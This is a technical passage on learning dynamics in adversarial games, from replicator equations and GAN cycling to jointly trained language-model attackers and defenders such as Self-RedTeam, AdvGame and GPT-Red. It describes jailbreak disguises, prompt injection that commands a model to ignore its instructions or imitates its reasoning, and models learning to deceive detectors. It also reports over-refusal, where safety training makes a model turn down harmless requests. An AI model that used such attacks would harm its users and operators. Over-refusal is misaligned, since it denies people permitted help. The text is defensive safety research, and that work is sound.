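A program could also apply gradient ascent to x itself, which gives dx/dt = 4 − 8y until x reaches 0 or 1. The three versions differ mainly in how long a learner takes to abandon a nearly pure strategy.

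| Rule | Factor in front of 4 − 8y | Slowdown at x = 0.01 compared with x = 0.5 | Time for x to rise from 1% to 50% if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on x itself | 1 | none | 0.12 |
| Cross's rule, multiplicative weights | x(1 − x) | 25 times | 1.15 |
| Policy gradient with a sigmoid | x²(1 − x)² | 640 times | 27 |

The times in the last column are not strictly comparable, because a programmer can choose a higher learning rate. But if policy gradient's learning rate is quadrupled to match the replicator equation's speed at x = 0.5, it still needs 6.8 units of time to get from 1% to 50%.

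The extra factor does not change where the rates rise and fall, and the paths are still closed cycles. Dividing one equation by the other separates x from y as before, which gives a new conserved quantity. Small cycles around (0.25, 0.5) take about 24 units of time instead of 5.1. In large cycles the learners spend most of their time near the edges, so an observer could easily believe the contest is over.

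The argument about averages over a cycle still holds as long as each side has two actions, but the integral of 1/(x²(1 − x)²) replaces the log-odds. Manipulation still averages 25% and checking 50%, so the penalty paradox also applies to policy-gradient learners.

This no longer holds with more actions. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the two equations in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. The time-averaged strategies converge to the Nash equilibrium under the replicator equation, but not under policy gradient.

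Hennes and colleagues also show how slow adaptation hurts a learner. In repeated matching pennies, a player who wins by matching faces an opponent who plays heads in the first 40% of rounds and tails in the rest. They measure regret, the learner's shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, here tails. The regret of policy gradient grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the best step size for each length of game. When they add a third action that always loses, policy gradient's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while that of multiplicative weights stays constant.

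By the time the opponent switches, policy gradient has made tails so unlikely that the parameter for tails barely moves. The useless third action makes the problem worse because its parameter also falls very slowly, and it gains probability as heads declines.

### Removing the factor

Hennes and colleagues' remedy, Neural Replicator Dynamics, omits from the gradient calculation the derivative of the function that turns parameters into probabilities. In the marketplace, the update becomes dθ/dt = 4 − 8y, without the factor x(1 − x). Converting θ into x then gives the replicator equation.

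When the learner stores a separate parameter for each action and sees all payoffs, the method is identical to multiplicative weights. It also works when a neural network computes the parameters, the case Hennes and colleagues designed it for. It then no longer matches the replicator equation exactly, because a network's weights affect many situations at once.

Experiments compared Neural Replicator Dynamics with policy gradient on two simplified forms of poker and on Goofspiel, a card game based on bidding. The learners used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each, and the rewards were reversed at intervals during training. In all three games, across 40 random starts, Neural Replicator Dynamics approached equilibrium faster than policy gradient and ended closer to it.

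Hennes and colleagues added an entropy cost to these runs and tuned its size for each method, so the runs do not test the replicator equation on its own. The cost penalises nearly pure strategies and damps cycles in much the same way as logit noise, which also appears in Boltzmann Q-learning. The comparison supports the claim that removing the factor helps a learner adapt, but the damping is also partly responsible for the approach to equilibrium.

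Removing the factor x makes updates noisier when a learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. At x = 0.01, the seller's program tries manipulation once in a hundred encounters, so it has to multiply the update from that encounter by 100 to get the right average. In policy gradient, the small factor x cancels this multiplication, so the same factor that slows learning near the edges also limits the noise. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the updates vary much more without the cancellation, and proposes a method that lies between the two.

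Some other policy-gradient methods also lack the extra factor. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) analyses a version of PPO whose continuous-time limit is a replicator equation if the learner's estimates of each action's value are exact. In practice the learner must estimate these values while it changes its policy, so the match is again approximate.

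### Recurrence with more than two actions

Learners that follow the replicator equation return exactly to their starting point when each side has two actions. With more actions, they may never return to it exactly, but in zero-sum games they repeatedly come arbitrarily close, a behavior called Poincaré recurrence.

Volume preservation in log-odds coordinates implies recurrence if the game also has an interior equilibrium, because a conserved quantity then keeps every path away from the edges. A patch of starting points that keeps its volume as it moves within a bounded region must eventually overlap with one of its earlier positions.

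The conserved quantity is the sum of the players' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the marketplace, the two divergences need different weights because the players' stakes differ. The quantity H in the reference example equals a constant minus the sum of 4 times the seller's divergence and 8 times the platform's.

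Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, extend earlier recurrence results for two or more players to zero-sum contests within a single population. They prove that play is recurrent if and only if an interior equilibrium exists. Otherwise, every strategy that no equilibrium uses dies out. They also report that Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved recurrence in 2018 for a much larger family of continuous-time learning rules, called follow-the-regularised-leader. These rules choose the strategy whose record so far, minus a penalty for extreme choices, is best.

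Boone and Piliouras give an example in which rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that loses heavily to the other three and always dies out. Depending on the starting point, the other three then either settle at equal shares or keep cycling, so a contest may not settle even after a useless tactic disappears.

The marketplace with hidden fakes and an advanced check meets the conditions for recurrence. So two programs that followed the replicator equation there would return close to any earlier mixture of tactics, though this could take a very long time.

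Although play does not settle, its averages approach the equilibrium. A learner that follows the replicator equation has a total regret of at most ln(1/p), where p is the smallest initial probability of any action. For a seller's program that starts at x = 0.5, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the contest lasts and whatever the platform does. The regret per encounter therefore vanishes over time. When this holds for both sides of a zero-sum game, neither can gain much by changing its average strategy if the other keeps to its own, so the averages are an approximate equilibrium.

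### What finite steps do

A computer program learns in steps of finite size. The simplest way to turn the replicator equation into steps is Euler's method, which adds h times the current rate of change to x and y. Near the interior fixed point of the reference example, where the frequency ω satisfies ω² = 1.5, each step multiplies the size of a disturbance by

√(1 + h²ω²).

With h = 0.1 this is 1.0075, so a disturbance doubles in about 93 steps, or a little less than two cycles. A swing of one percentage point grows to eight points in about 280 steps. Reducing h to 0.01 only postpones the doubling to about 9,200 steps.

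During a step, both programs act on rates that were correct only at the start of the step. For small steps, this therefore has the same effect as a reporting delay of h.

Large steps can also produce impossible values. At x = 0.9 and y = 0, an Euler step of 0.5 raises x to 1.08. Pandit, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2018), in *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics*, work out when this can happen in a single population with two strategies. They also show that multiplying the payoff differences by a large enough factor, which has the same effect as a longer step, can make the population's behaviour chaotic. The continuous equation with a single rate cannot produce chaos.

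Multiplicative weights always stays between 0 and 1, because it multiplies odds. But near the fixed point it amplifies disturbances by the same 1.0075 per step. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the divergence from the equilibrium never decreases, and play moves towards the boundary from every other interior starting point. Their result also covers unequal or decreasing step sizes and other follow-the-regularised-leader rules.

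Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for constant steps. The proof assumes payoffs between −1 and 1, steps of at most 1/4, and a fully mixed equilibrium at which the players do not start. It compares the divergence before and after a step. To first order, the changes on the two sides cancel because the game is zero-sum. The remaining change is proportional to the variance of each player's payoffs across its actions, which is positive everywhere except at equilibrium. The divergence therefore grows without limit, and for any chosen threshold, there is a time after which at least one action always has a probability below it.

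But the action need not stay rare. Cheung also proves that in a two-player game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, if the step is small enough, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall below any threshold, however small, and recover above a fixed level. In the marketplace, outbreaks of manipulation would alternate with longer and longer periods of almost none. A tiny probability can always recover until the computer rounds it to zero, whereas a finite population can't recover the action once it loses its last manipulator.

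Average rates of manipulation and checking can converge to 25% and 50% while the actual rates swing ever more widely, so an engineer who monitored only the averages would miss the swings. Under multiplicative weights, the average of 4 − 8y over T steps is the total change in u divided by hT. It approaches zero as long as u grows more slowly than T, even if the swings in u keep widening. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar result for gradient descent with a fixed step in zero-sum games with two actions per side. Play moves away from equilibrium, but regret per round approaches zero.

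### Optimistic updates

Since the drift comes from reacting to slightly old information, a learner can counter it by extrapolating. An optimistic update replaces the latest payoff advantage with a forecast of the next one, assuming that the most recent change will repeat itself. If A is the advantage of manipulating, the seller's program uses

u(new) = u(old) + h(2A(now) − A(before)).

The program only has to store one earlier value and doesn't need to know the platform's payoffs. If both programs use optimistic updates with h = 0.1, each step multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.992 instead of 1.0075, so the disturbance halves in about 90 steps. In the reference example, small disturbances die out for any step size h below about 0.47.

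For starting points further from the equilibrium, the standard convergence theorem for optimistic multiplicative weights requires a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium and a sufficiently small constant step size. The strategies themselves then converge, not just their averages. The reference example has a unique equilibrium, and rescaling its payoffs to make it zero-sum changes only the two step sizes.

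*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves convergence for a related method, in which players respond to the opponent's anticipated best reply. It too assumes a unique equilibrium, which is a mild assumption because a zero-sum game with randomly drawn payoffs almost never has more than one. Players can start from any strategies that give every action a positive probability. Their divergence from equilibrium falls in every round until they are close to it, and from there the update converges to the equilibrium.

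Convergence can still be slow when the equilibrium lies near an edge. If the payoff deduction for a check is 0.04 instead of 1, manipulation at the fixed point is 1% and ω² falls from 1.5 to about 0.08. With optimistic updates and a step size of 0.1, a small disturbance takes about 1,750 steps to halve.

Having the programs take turns updating also stops the drift near the fixed point. If the platform updates y only after seeing the seller's new x, its newer information offsets the seller's older information, and small swings neither grow nor shrink. Boone and Piliouras report that alternating updates, which come from simulations in physics, preserve recurrence in zero-sum games. Logit noise can also outweigh the drift. In the reference example with h = 0.1, a noise level T of about 0.08 is enough.

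Optimistic updates settle the marketplace only if both sides use them. If the seller's program extrapolates and the platform's does not, the seller's lead roughly cancels the platform's lag, and small swings persist almost unchanged. A platform cannot choose the sellers' learning rule, and sellers have little reason to adopt optimistic updates, because in the basic equations their average payoff is zero whether the rates settle or cycle.

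## Neural attackers and defenders trained together

The learning programs in the marketplace each adjusted one number, the probability of manipulating or of checking. A language model that writes attacks has billions of weights and can produce any text. Joint optimisation trains such an attacker and a defender at the same time, each against the current version of the other. Developers do this because a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks tends to learn only that set. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness and OpenAI's attempt to overcome it with an attacker that keeps learning.

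### Which assumptions change

In the replicator equation, the payoff of a manipulation changes only because the checking rate changes. When the attacker and defender are trained together, the quality of attacks and checks changes too, so the detection power q depends on training and the two sides circle a moving fixed point. The rewards can also change, as in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains the evaluator that judges the outcome together with the attacker and the defender.

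The replicator equation also lets each strategy grow according to its own payoff. A neural network has no separate weight for each tactic, so a training step that makes one response more likely also changes its responses to many other prompts. A defender that learns to refuse requests for malware may start refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process. For a network that follows the Neural Replicator Dynamics update in very small steps, the log-odds of tactic i change at the rate

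Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ × (advantage of tactic j),

where Kᵢⱼ measures how far a step that promotes tactic j also promotes tactic i. The replicator equation is the special case in which each tactic affects only itself. In a real network, K also changes during training.

New tactics can appear without anyone adding them to a list. Strictly, none of them is new, because a language model gives every possible text some probability from the start. But training can reinforce only the texts it samples, and it will practically never sample most possible texts until other changes have made them more likely.

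The order of moves also matters. A moderator decides whether to check before knowing what a seller has done, but a language model reads the prompt before it answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to argue that its training game has a single equilibrium. If the defender can choose its response to each prompt separately, the best response does not depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The defender has no reason to give up a good response when an attack becomes rare, so the cycle of the inspection game cannot start.

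The cycle can return because of the overlap between responses, or because the defender may be unable to tell the sender's intention from the prompt. Suppose the defender gains 3 by refusing a harmful request and loses 1 by refusing a harmless one. If a share x of the people who send a certain text mean harm, refusing gains the defender 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only when x exceeds 25%. The moderators in the reference example have the same payoff advantage. Attackers who disguise their requests as harmless ones therefore face a defender much like the moderators.

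### The one-parameter GAN

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an early form of joint optimisation, the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, produces artificial images, and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones. Training often failed to converge. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) explained part of the problem with the Dirac-GAN, an example small enough to solve by hand.

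All the real data in this example are the number 0. The generator always produces a single number θ, and the discriminator gives any number z the score ψz. Each network therefore has one parameter. The discriminator raises the quantity f(ψθ) and the generator lowers it, where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) is the loss from the original GAN. In continuous time, training follows

dθ/dt = −ψ f′(ψθ) and dψ/dt = θ f′(ψθ).

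At the equilibrium, θ and ψ are both zero, so the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score. If training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the discriminator increases its slope ψ, which pushes the generator towards 0. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

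Multiplying the first equation by θ and the second by ψ and adding the results gives zero, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and every path is a circle. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are ±i/2. As in the inspection game, neither side's parameter directly affects its own rate of change there. Even if the generator matches the data exactly, nothing pushes the discriminator towards a slope of zero.

With simultaneous gradient steps of size h, each step multiplies a small disturbance by

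√(1 + h²/4).

This is the formula for Euler steps in the marketplace with a frequency of 1/2 instead of 1.22. At h = 0.1 a disturbance doubles in about 555 steps. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance from equilibrium grows at every step, for any positive step size and any starting point except the equilibrium. When the two networks take turns and the steps are not too large, the outward drift disappears in their simulations and training settles into stable cycles.

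A penalty of γψ²/2 on the discriminator's slope cures the circling. It adds −γψ to the discriminator's equation, so the trace becomes −γ and the eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

With γ below 1, disturbances oscillate and shrink at the rate γ/2. At γ = 1 they stop oscillating, and a penalty above 1 slows the return. At γ = 2, the slower part of a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 0.13, compared with 0.5 at γ = 1. The penalty acts directly only on the discriminator, but this is enough because the generator reacts to the discriminator. Rising check costs damp the marketplace in the same way, although they directly affect only the moderators.

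With finite steps, the penalty must also outweigh the drift the steps cause. The square of the growth factor per step is 1 − hγ + h²/4 for γ below 1, so disturbances shrink only if γ exceeds h/4. At h = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 0.025. Mescheder and colleagues show that adding noise to the real and generated data has a similar effect. Any amount of noise makes the equilibrium attracting for small enough steps, and the oscillation disappears when the noise has variance 2.

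Unregularised GANs do not always cycle. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had earlier proved that training converges if it starts near the equilibrium and the data are spread over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images do not meet this condition because they occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. In their tests on two-dimensional data, regularised training did only slightly better than unregularised training.

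The difference was much larger on images. Without regularisation, training quickly ended in mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. With a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images, training was stable on a thousand classes of objects and on faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024. The remedy from the small example also worked in practice, but here it prevented mode collapse, which could not occur in the small example because that generator had only one output.

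*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) applies a more recent loss to the same example and obtains the same equations of motion, so training still cycles without regularisation.

### One network in both roles

The generator and discriminator have separate weights, but some recent safety training uses a single language model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. A training step that improves the attacker then also changes the defender.

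The following calculation is illustrative and does not model a particular network. Suppose that every update to one role of the reference example also shifts the other role by a fraction ε of that update. With u and v as the log-odds of manipulating and checking, the equations become

du/dt = (4 − 8y) + ε(4x − 1) and

dv/dt = (4x − 1) + ε(4 − 8y).

The interior fixed point stays at (0.25, 0.5) for any ε between −1 and 1, because both payoff advantages are still zero there. But each rate now affects its own growth. If manipulation rises, checking becomes more profitable, and the updates that promote checking also promote manipulation. This adds 0.75ε to the trace. If checking rises, manipulation becomes less profitable, and the updates that discourage manipulation also discourage checking, which adds −2ε. The trace is therefore

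**0.75ε − 2ε = −1.25ε.**

At ε = 0.1 each swing is about 28% smaller than the last, and at ε = −0.1 each is about 38% larger. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the payoff table alone is not enough to predict whether two roles of one network will settle.

A positive ε would mean that a model becomes more inclined to defend as it becomes more inclined to attack, perhaps because it recognises the tricks it uses. A negative ε would mean that attacking and defending interfere with each other, which widens the swings in this example. Paulus and colleagues warn of such interference, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that a model that learns to refuse may also refuse to write attacks.

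The effect of ε's sign also depends on how fast each role learns. If the defender's updates were more than 2.7 times as large, a positive ε would widen the swings and a negative one would damp them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rescale the two roles' learning signals separately, which they found critical for a single model to learn from opposite rewards. In the calculation, this rescaling could make a stable contest unstable, or the reverse.

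An experimenter could estimate ε for a real model by copying the model, training the copy on the attacker's data alone, and measuring how the copy's refusals change. The result would probably vary with the kind of prompt and the stage of training.

### Self-play for safety

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. One language model plays both roles in the following game:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should look innocent but stay harmful, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
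2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers or refuses.
3. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

The defender receives a reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite of this reward, plus smaller rewards for following the format and keeping the original intent. Each role can reason privately before it acts.

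Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the basic zero-sum game, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns zero reward, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is challenging in practice.

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for 200 steps each. For Qwen2.5-14B, which already had safety training, the success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 74% to 37%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that keeps refining its prompt, fell from 22% to 11%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

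Training against a changing attacker also worked better than training against fixed attacks. A defender trained on fixed attacks and given the same additional training on ordinary conversations still failed on 51% of the WildJailbreak requests. This comparison supports joint optimisation more directly than the one with the original model, because both defenders received safety training.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The replicator equation predicts this difference, because the tactic with the highest payoff takes over when the opponent is fixed, but several tactics can stay in use when the opponent changes.

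During self-play, the attacker's success declined and the defender became steadily better at avoiding harm. Liu and colleagues do not report cycling, but their training curves are only weak evidence against it. The learning rate had fallen to about a third of its initial value by step 200, which slows any movement and can make the contest look settled. The curves are averages over three runs, so oscillations with different timing could cancel out. A penalty for moving away from the original model may also have damped any cycling, much as logit noise does.

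The design also rules out cycles in the overall manipulation rate, because Liu and colleagues fix the harmful share of the original requests at one half in advance. The attacker can change the disguise but cannot attack less often when the defender becomes stricter. A cycle could appear only in the disguises and in the defender's responses to them.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also describes a single network that alternates between writing harmful prompts and answering them safely.

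### Separate networks and averaged weights

Paulus and colleagues instead train two separate networks in a method called AdvGame. They also drop the zero-sum reward, because it could let an attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker gains when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The judge picks the better of two responses, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each one.

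The table compares several versions of the method with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. It gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three benchmarks of harmful requests.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO, which uses scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame with comparisons and averaged weights | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
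| The same, but the attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| The same, but with scores instead of comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| The same, but without averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The best version is much safer than Self-RedTeam, but separate weights can't explain the whole difference. The version in the third row of the table also has separate networks, yet it is only about two percentage points better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench. Without averaged weights, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three benchmarks. No two rows differ only in whether weights are shared, so the experiment does not show whether sharing is harmful.

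Joint optimisation lowers attack success less than averaging the weights does. When the attacker learns only to follow the format, attack success on WildJailbreak rises from 8.5% to 16.6%. Removing the averaged weights raises it to 49.5%.

Both networks learn from attacks and responses generated by slowly changing copies of themselves, whose weights are running averages over past training steps. In the marketplace, reacting to an average of the other side's past behaviour would add delay and make the swings grow, but here averaging made training steadier. This suggests that the instability was not the cycle of the inspection game. Paulus and colleagues suspect that a model without averaging overfits to its most recent changes.

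Paulus and colleagues also observed instability with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. The defender's reward fluctuated erratically and declined over time. This could be cycling, noise or an attacker that exploits the judge, and it is impossible to tell which from a reward curve. They say better settings might make GRPO work. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender with GRPO, but with more detailed rewards and a staged curriculum.

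Along with the safety gains, one of the two models that Paulus and colleagues trained turned down many more harmless requests. Llama3.1-8B complied with 99% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests before AdvGame and 70% after. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only from 100% to 94%.

### Escalation against many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a language model that specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that another model reads, such as an email or a web page. Wallace and colleagues report that its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red can test a draft attack on the defender, read the response and revise the draft before submitting it.

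In smaller self-play experiments with an internal attacker and one of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models as defender, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. Wallace and colleagues explain that the defender learned to resist one type of attack and the attacker then switched to another. A plot of the success rate looks much like the cycles in the marketplace.

They then tested saved versions of the attacker, called checkpoints, against earlier and later checkpoints of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. This is escalation rather than cycling, by the test biologists apply to hosts and parasites.

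The types of attack also changed in a consistent direction. Early attacks were simply commands to the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's text as its own. Old attacks may have failed to return because resistance to them takes little to maintain, unlike the advanced check in the marketplace.

This evidence of escalation comes from one type of task, in which the attacker tries to make the defender break higher-priority instructions. It is still more informative than a training curve because it compares versions that were never trained against each other.

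In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was also learning, so self-play alone does not guarantee variety. Training against several defenders with different strengths helped because the attacker learned to target the weaknesses of each defender it faced. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked against one often failed against others.

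OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On the other attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. It also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, but the people who wrote them in 2025 could not adapt them to the new model. These results measure resistance to known attackers and don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker that trains against it for a long time.

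A low success rate is also hard to interpret when the judge can make mistakes. Training against a detector can make a model honest or teach it to deceive undetected. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) says that OpenAI's automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

### Payoff tables from saved checkpoints

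The replicator equation can still be useful for neural networks if each strategy is a whole saved network. A checkpoint does not change after it is saved, so its average payoff against another checkpoint is a fixed number that an experimenter can measure. The steps are:

1. Save the attacker and the defender at regular intervals during training.
2. Let every saved attacker play against every saved defender on the same tasks, and record both sides' average payoffs.
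3. Use the resulting table to forecast how the contest will continue.
4. Train the next pair of checkpoints and compare the forecast with their results.

The table below shows the attacker's success rate in two invented examples, first a contest that cycles and then one that escalates.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 10% / 10% | 30% / 5% | 60% / 2% |
| Attacker 2 | 60% / 30% | 10% / 10% | 30% / 5% |
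| Attacker 3 | 30% / 60% | 60% / 30% | 10% / 10% |

An engineer who tested each attacker only against the defender from the same stage of training would see a 10% success rate every time in both examples. The examples differ in the other cells. In the cycling example, the third defender resists the third attacker but no longer resists the first, which succeeds 60% of the time. In the escalating example, each new attacker or defender does better than the previous one against every opponent.

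If the attacker's payoff is its success rate and the defender's is the opposite, the replicator equation predicts that the third attacker and third defender take over in the escalating example. In the cycling example, the checkpoints' shares keep moving around an equal mixture, and the success rate averages 33%.

α-Rank is another way to analyse such a table, and it also works for contests with more than two sides. *α-Rank* (2019) introduced the method and applied it to versions of the chess program AlphaZero from different stages of its training. As *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) explains, α-Rank assigns a population to each side and lets individuals occasionally switch strategy. As in the model of rare random switching, each population uses a single checkpoint most of the time, until another takes over.

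The parameter α determines how strongly payoffs influence these takeovers. When α is very large, a new checkpoint takes over only if it does at least as well as the old one against the current opponent. The score of a pair of checkpoints is the share of time the populations spend there in the long run. In the escalating example, the pair made up of the third attacker and third defender has a score of 1. In the cycling example, all nine pairs have the same score, because the populations can move from any pair to any other through a series of improvements. Such a group of pairs is called a Markov–Conley chain.

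The two examples also lead to different forecasts for the fourth attacker. If the contest cycles, the fourth attacker should resemble the first, with success rates of about 10%, 30% and 60% against the three saved defenders. If it escalates, we can predict from the table only that none of the saved attackers will beat the third defender more than 10% of the time. A fourth attacker that succeeds 40% of the time against it is doing something that none of the saved attackers does. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as assuming that the next attacker will perform like the last one.

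The cells have to be accurate enough to give the right ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that researchers rarely know the exact payoffs and have to estimate them from sampled games. With 200 attacks per cell, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so two attackers with true rates of 30% and 27% could easily appear in the wrong order. This matters most when α is very large, because the ranking then depends only on which payoff is higher, however small the difference.

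Success rates may also be the wrong payoffs. A defender that refuses everything would have the best success rates in the table but be useless. The defender's payoff should therefore include how well it answers harmless requests, and the attacker's should include the effort of finding an attack. The two payoffs are then no longer exact opposites, so the experimenter needs a separate table for each side.

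The forecast describes what would happen if people copied successful checkpoints, whereas training changes the networks themselves. It can therefore help a developer judge whether old attacks are likely to return, but it can't predict how many training steps that would take. The developer could use it to decide whether to keep old attackers in the training set. In the cycling example, dropping the first attacker would leave the third defender open to attacks that the first defender had learned to resist.
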